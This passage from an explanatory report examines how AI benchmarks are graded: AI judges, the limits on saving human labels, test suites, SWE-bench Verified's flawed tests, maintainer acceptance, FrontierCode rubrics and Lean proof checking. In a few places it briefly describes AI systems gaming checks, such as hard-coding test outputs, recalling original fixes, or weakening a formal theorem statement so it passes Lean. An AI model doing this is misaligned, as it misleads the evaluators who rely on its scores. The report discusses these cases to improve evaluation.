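Part of the problem was that the models used a different standard from the researchers. Both were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models often chose the proposal that answered it better. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about 23% of the other 18 pairs right. Guessing would get about half right, so on these pairs Fable 5 seems to have consistently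 preferred something the researchers didn't. Removing the original question raised models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points.

Being good at other tasks doesn't guarantee good judgment here. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reported a rerun in which one newer model scored below chance and two others scored near it. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by 10 points, and the pairs are not independent because many share a proposal. The test can't reliably rank the models, but it gives little reason to trust any of them with this kind of decision.

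It also can't show that the researchers chose the better proposals, since nobody carried out the proposed research to see which produced more useful results. Their discussions showed that 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about what would happen, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, and 17% from someone misreading a proposal. A model that predicted results better than the researchers would lose points wherever its choices differed from theirs.

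The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might improve the labels but would also make them more expensive.

### How much human labelling a judge can save

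Test-makers can keep some human labels and use a judge for the rest. People label a random sample of responses, while the judge marks a much larger number. A simple way to combine the results is

estimated score = judge's average over all responses + average of (human label − judge's verdict) over the sample.

If the judge is too generous by five points, the sample shows this and the formula subtracts it. The large number of verdicts also reduces the effect of luck in choosing the sample. Suppose that people alone would need to label n responses to reach a certain precision. With the judge's verdicts weighted in the best way, they need only

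(1 − ρ²) × n,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that this saving is small when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. In that case, no method of correcting the judge can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. In a simple version of the problem, the assumptions are:

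- Each response is either right or wrong.
- The human labels are correct and cover a random sample.
- The judge does better than guessing, but its verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers.
- The judge's verdicts cost nothing, so there can be as many as the test-maker wants.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge gives the right verdict 90% of the time. In 100 answers, the model and the judge each make about ten mistakes. If the judge is equally likely to err on right and wrong answers, using it reduces the human labels a test needs from 1,000 to about 610. If the judge errs only by rejecting right answers, the most helpful pattern in this example, the test still needs 556. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were smaller than the theoretical limit.

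The limit doesn't apply when the judge is better at grading than the model is at answering, which is possible if answers are easy to check. With a judge that is right 99% of the time, the same test of the 90% model would need only about 100 human labels. But once a model also answers 99% of questions correctly, that judge can again save no more than half of the human labels.

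## Checking by running code or verifying proofs

Some answers are easy to check by running something, without a copy of the right answer. In the two main kinds of execution-based checking, a grader runs a program and looks at its output, or a proof checker goes through every step of a proof written in a formal language.

### How the two checks work

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks what comes back. Suppose the task is to write a function called `unique` that takes a list of numbers and returns a list with each of those numbers once. A suite could contain two tests:

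```
assert unique([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]
assert unique([4, 4, 4]) == [4]
```

Each line runs the function on one list and raises an error if the result differs from the list on the right. In most benchmarks, a response counts as correct only if it passes every test.

The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Someone first writes a theorem, such as "for every whole number n there is a prime number p larger than n", in Lean. The proof is also code, and it derives the theorem from definitions, axioms and results already in Lean's library. A small core program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic.

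Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes any prime factor p of 1 × 2 × … × n + 1. This p must be larger than n, because otherwise it would also divide 1 × 2 × … × n, and so would divide 1. Another proof uses the numbers 2^(2^k) + 1, which are 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on. No two of them share a prime factor, so each has a prime factor that none of the others has. Lean accepts both proofs, and would accept any other correct proof, including one nobody has thought of yet.

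Tests work the same way, because they check only what a program does. `unique` could compare every pair of numbers, sort the list first or use a method that the suite's author has never seen. Adding references makes it less likely that a valid answer is missing, but a good check doesn't need references.

Running code can also show that a system has beaten an expert. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley took 48 computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. An AI agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write better code than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. A grader that scored the new code by its similarity to the original would have counted many of these improvements as mistakes.

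Most test suites still have a maximum score, since a program either passes or fails. A passing program that finishes in a second scores the same as one that takes a minute, unless the suite tests for speed.

### A wrong program that passes and a right one that fails

Somebody also has to choose the inputs and decide what counts as a correct result. Here are three versions of `unique`:

- The first drops a number if it equals the one just before it. This is wrong, because it leaves [3, 1, 3, 2] unchanged.
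- The second sorts the numbers and drops repeats. This is right, because the task doesn't specify an order.
- The third keeps each number where it first appears, which is also right.

Suite A contains the two tests above, and suites B and C have one test each.

| Test | Drops neighbours (wrong) | Sorts (right) | Keeps first (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: [1, 1, 2] gives [1, 2] | Pass | Pass | Pass |
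| A: [4, 4, 4] gives [4] | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: [3, 1, 3, 2] gives [3, 1, 2] | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| C: [3, 1, 3, 2] gives 1, 2 and 3 once each, in any order | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Suite A passes the wrong program because it only tests adjacent repeats. Suite B catches that program but also rejects the one that sorts, which is a correct but unlisted answer. In the earlier formula for a measured score, suite A raises α, the chance that a wrong answer earns the point, and suite B lowers s, the chance that a right answer does.

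Suite C gets all three right. Its test resembles a property criterion because it describes what any correct result must be like, whereas suite B's test contains one particular answer. But suite C would still pass a program that crashes on an empty list, because tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. A program could even pass by storing the right outputs for those inputs, which is one reason benchmarks usually hide their tests.

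In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues measured how much weak tests inflate success rates. They started from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with fewer than ten tests each on average. Their software, EvalPlus, produced about 80 times as many tests by having ChatGPT suggest new inputs and then altering them automatically. Across 26 models, success rates fell by up to 28.9%. Two open models beat ChatGPT on the new tests but not on the original ones, so the weak tests had also affected the ranking.

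New test inputs are easy to generate, but each one needs a correct output, which EvalPlus got by running a reference program. The extra tests were therefore only as reliable as that program, and EvalPlus found defects in the original reference programs for 18 of the 164 tasks.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to solve it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that two sets of tests decide the result. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second set already passes and is run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

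The tests come from the same project, where a programmer wrote them to check one particular fix. Many were unsuitable for grading other fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks. Three engineers reviewed each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500 tasks, which became SWE-bench Verified. AI companies used it as a standard measure of coding ability for more than a year.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws that could make the tests reject correct solutions.

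| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function expects. The tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose but the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another task describes only one of the three problems that the original fix dealt with, but its tests cover all three.

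The 138 tasks were not a random sample, and a task that a strong model keeps failing is more likely to have bad tests. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. That is well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had previously estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that estimate and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

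A programmer who solved every problem correctly but failed the 82 sets of tests that OpenAI considered flawed would score about 84%. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, at 97.0%. If that run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82 sets of tests.

Some of the required names may be easy to guess from the surrounding code, and the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. But a model can also pass by remembering the original fix. The projects are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for some tasks. On one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the project had added a parameter with that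 name around that time. Knowing what the test's author did can earn a model points that skill alone might not, much as a system can gain points by sharing the mistakes in an answer key.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Engineers marked 249 of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, marked 200. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review. Missing tests are harder to detect than overly strict ones because they don't produce failed solutions to investigate.

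In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. Its publishers would report what audits have found, which unstated requirements the tests contain, whether solutions have leaked, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. Readers could then see how much of a score depends on disputed tasks, though the tests themselves wouldn't be fixed.

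### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a sound test suite checks only part of what makes a change to a program good. Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgements. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without being told who had written each change.

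The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the realistic maximum and divided every acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, the models' average score was about 24 points lower under the maintainers than under the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

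Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. So the tests were sometimes too weak even to check whether the code worked.

METR also checked for the opposite error, where tests reject a valid change. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and it asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR asked whether the tests had rejected one of a few particular solutions, many of them by weaker models. As models make fewer real mistakes, bad tests will account for a growing share of their remaining failures.

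The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed. The models also had a single attempt, while a human programmer can revise a change after a maintainer's comments, so METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The 68% may be the more lasting result, because it shows that maintainers often reject code that their own projects have already accepted.

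### How FrontierCode combines tests and judgement

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure whether a maintainer would accept a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how maintainers of open-source projects wrote its tasks and rubrics, spending more than 40 hours on each. A rubric can combine several kinds of check:

| Check | How it works |
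|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | Run the new code and look at the results |
| Commands | Run the project's own build and style checks |
| Adapted tests | A language model adjusts the tests to fit the names and wording in the new code, then the tests run as usual |
| Reversed tests | Run the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail |
| Scope limits | Check which files changed and by how much |
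| Judge | A language model reviews the change for qualities such as readability |

The adapted tests address the problem with `get_annotation`. If a correct solution uses a different name, the language model can change the name in the tests before they run. But this makes a model part of the grading again, and if it loosens a test too much, a wrong program can pass.

Reversed tests check whether the agent has tested its own work properly. If the agent's tests pass on code that still contains the bug, they don't detect the bug.

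Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse a change that failed it. A response that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. A mistake in a single blocker can therefore give a good change a score of zero. If a task has ten blockers, and each wrongly rejects 2% of good changes independently of the others, a good change scores zero 18% of the time. With 14 blockers, this rises to 25%.

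To find such mistakes, each task's author tries to pass with a lazy or wrong solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the rubric rejects it. The author also has to write four solutions of different quality and check that they receive different scores. Running these checks on the `unique` function would have exposed the faults in suites A and B.

A blocker can still depend on taste. In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program prints the same text either way, so no test of its output could detect the difference. The maintainer made this a blocker because the two methods could diverge if someone later changed the new function. That is a sensible reason, but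 METR's result suggests another maintainer of the same project might have accepted the code.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) is a harder version of FrontierCode, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a reported bug also fixes the same bug elsewhere in the code.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in points |
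|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its new Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 is 28 points on the new version, up from 10 on the old one. The tasks and the grading changed at the same time, so the scores can't show how much of the wider gap comes from stricter criteria.

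For 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Reviews by people and AI agents had often found subtle cases that the original code handled wrongly, and in one project an agent found a security hole. So a maintainer's acceptance doesn't guarantee that code is a safe reference either.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checked in Lean covers every case, not just the inputs chosen for a test suite. For example, a proof that `unique` works would apply to every possible list. The checker is also very reliable, though not perfect. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, mentions a 2026 bug that affected the soundness of its verdicts.

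But Lean only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. People have to confirm that this statement is the theorem they meant. The theorem about primes would read "for every n there is a p such that p is larger than n and p is prime". A small slip turns it into "for every n there is a p such that, if p is larger than n, then p is prime". Choosing p = 0 proves the second version, because 0 is never larger than n and an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Lean would accept that proof, which takes a line or two, even though it doesn't show that there are infinitely many primes.

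A faulty statement can also be impossible to prove. With ordinary subtraction, a − b + b always equals a. But Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, and Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The rule therefore fails for natural numbers when a = 2 and b = 3, because 0 + 3 is 3, not 2. In a benchmark, a statement like this makes the point impossible to earn, like a test that rejects every right answer, whereas the first kind of fault gives the point away, like a weak test.

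Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but the statement depends on definitions, which can contain mistakes. A file can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part, so a careful reader has Lean list every axiom the proof uses. These checks matter most when an AI system wrote the statement as well as the proof, since it may have made the theorem easier by accident or because that was the quickest way to pass Lean's check.

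Xena reports that about 45% of the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and that the three OpenAI soon withdrew over a sign error had none. This is consistent with Lean catching such errors, but three cases are too few to prove it. The post also warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's collection.

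Sometimes the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. This was true for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, according to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code matches only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the check covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume that it did.

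Sometimes a partial check covers the main question. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the idea that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure (roughly, the same rules for doing calculus on it). According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. This Lean proof doesn't cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many exceptions.

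### A rubric beside a fixed check

*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to separate near misses from hopeless attempts, since both score zero on a pass-or-fail check. The benchmark has 24 tasks based on measurements of gene activity at different positions in a tissue. In one, the agent has to work out what distinguishes the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to cancer that has spread elsewhere.

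The agent picks its conclusion from a fixed vocabulary, and a program compares it with the stored answer. This automatic check works more like a reference answer than a test suite, because it doesn't test whether the conclusion is biologically true. Diks and colleagues acknowledge that it can reject valid conclusions they didn't anticipate. They also dropped many published claims because they couldn't reproduce them from the data.

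The best systems passed the fixed check in 8 of 72 attempts. Four judges then scored 792 of the runs against rubrics listing the decisions that any sound analysis should get right, such as which groups of cells to compare. Runs that passed the check averaged 72.2% on the rubrics, compared with 45.8% for runs that failed.

The rubric score is therefore related to success. In a random pair of one passing and one failing run, the passing run would have the higher rubric score about 79% of the time. But only 47 of the 792 runs passed, so most high-scoring runs still failed. Of the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores, 34.2% reached the stored answer. A benchmark that used only the rubric would give high scores to many runs with wrong conclusions.

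Rubric averages also differed between models in ways that the fixed check didn't explain. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 tied for first with 8 passes each, but Gemini averaged 46.5% and GPT-5.5 about 63%. All four judges were OpenAI or Anthropic models, and runs by those two companies' models got the highest rubric scores. Those runs may have made more partial progress, or the judges may have preferred a familiar style of working. The judges agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because judges can share a preference.

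Diks and colleagues score the benchmark with the fixed check alone and use the rubric for diagnosis, which is probably the right division here. The rubric shows where a failed run went wrong. A failed run with a high rubric score is a good one for an expert to reread, because its last step may be mistaken or it may have reached a valid conclusion that the stored answer doesn't allow.

They also considered adding fixed checks for the intermediate steps, but telling the agent which results to report could have revealed how to solve the task. A rubric avoids this because the judge can apply it afterwards to whatever the agent did.

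FrontierCode counts rubric points for style and readability towards the score only after a change has passed every blocker. PaperBench's judge grades results after a fresh run of the agent's code. Both benchmarks use execution to check whether something worked before a judge considers how good it is, so a failure earns less even if it is well presented.

### Work that nobody can run

Many tasks can't be fully graded by running code or verifying a proof. A program can check that a discharge letter fits on one page, but not whether a worried patient would understand it. It can't determine whether a chatbot should refuse a request or whether an essay makes a good argument. Even in mathematics, Lean can't show that a theorem was worth proving or that its proof helps anyone understand why it is true.

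Other work can be checked by its results, but only slowly. A research team could carry out two proposals and see which taught them more. Doctors could follow patients to see whether a treatment plan helped, though a bad plan could harm the patients. The AI system being evaluated will often be out of date by the time the results arrive, and a single outcome may depend more on luck than on the quality of the proposal or plan.

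Tests are also inadequate when they cover only the part of a job that is easy to check. A spreadsheet can have correct formulas and still answer the wrong business question. OpenAI ended its audit of SWE-bench Verified by pointing to GDPval, which uses privately written tasks and human graders, and called this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".
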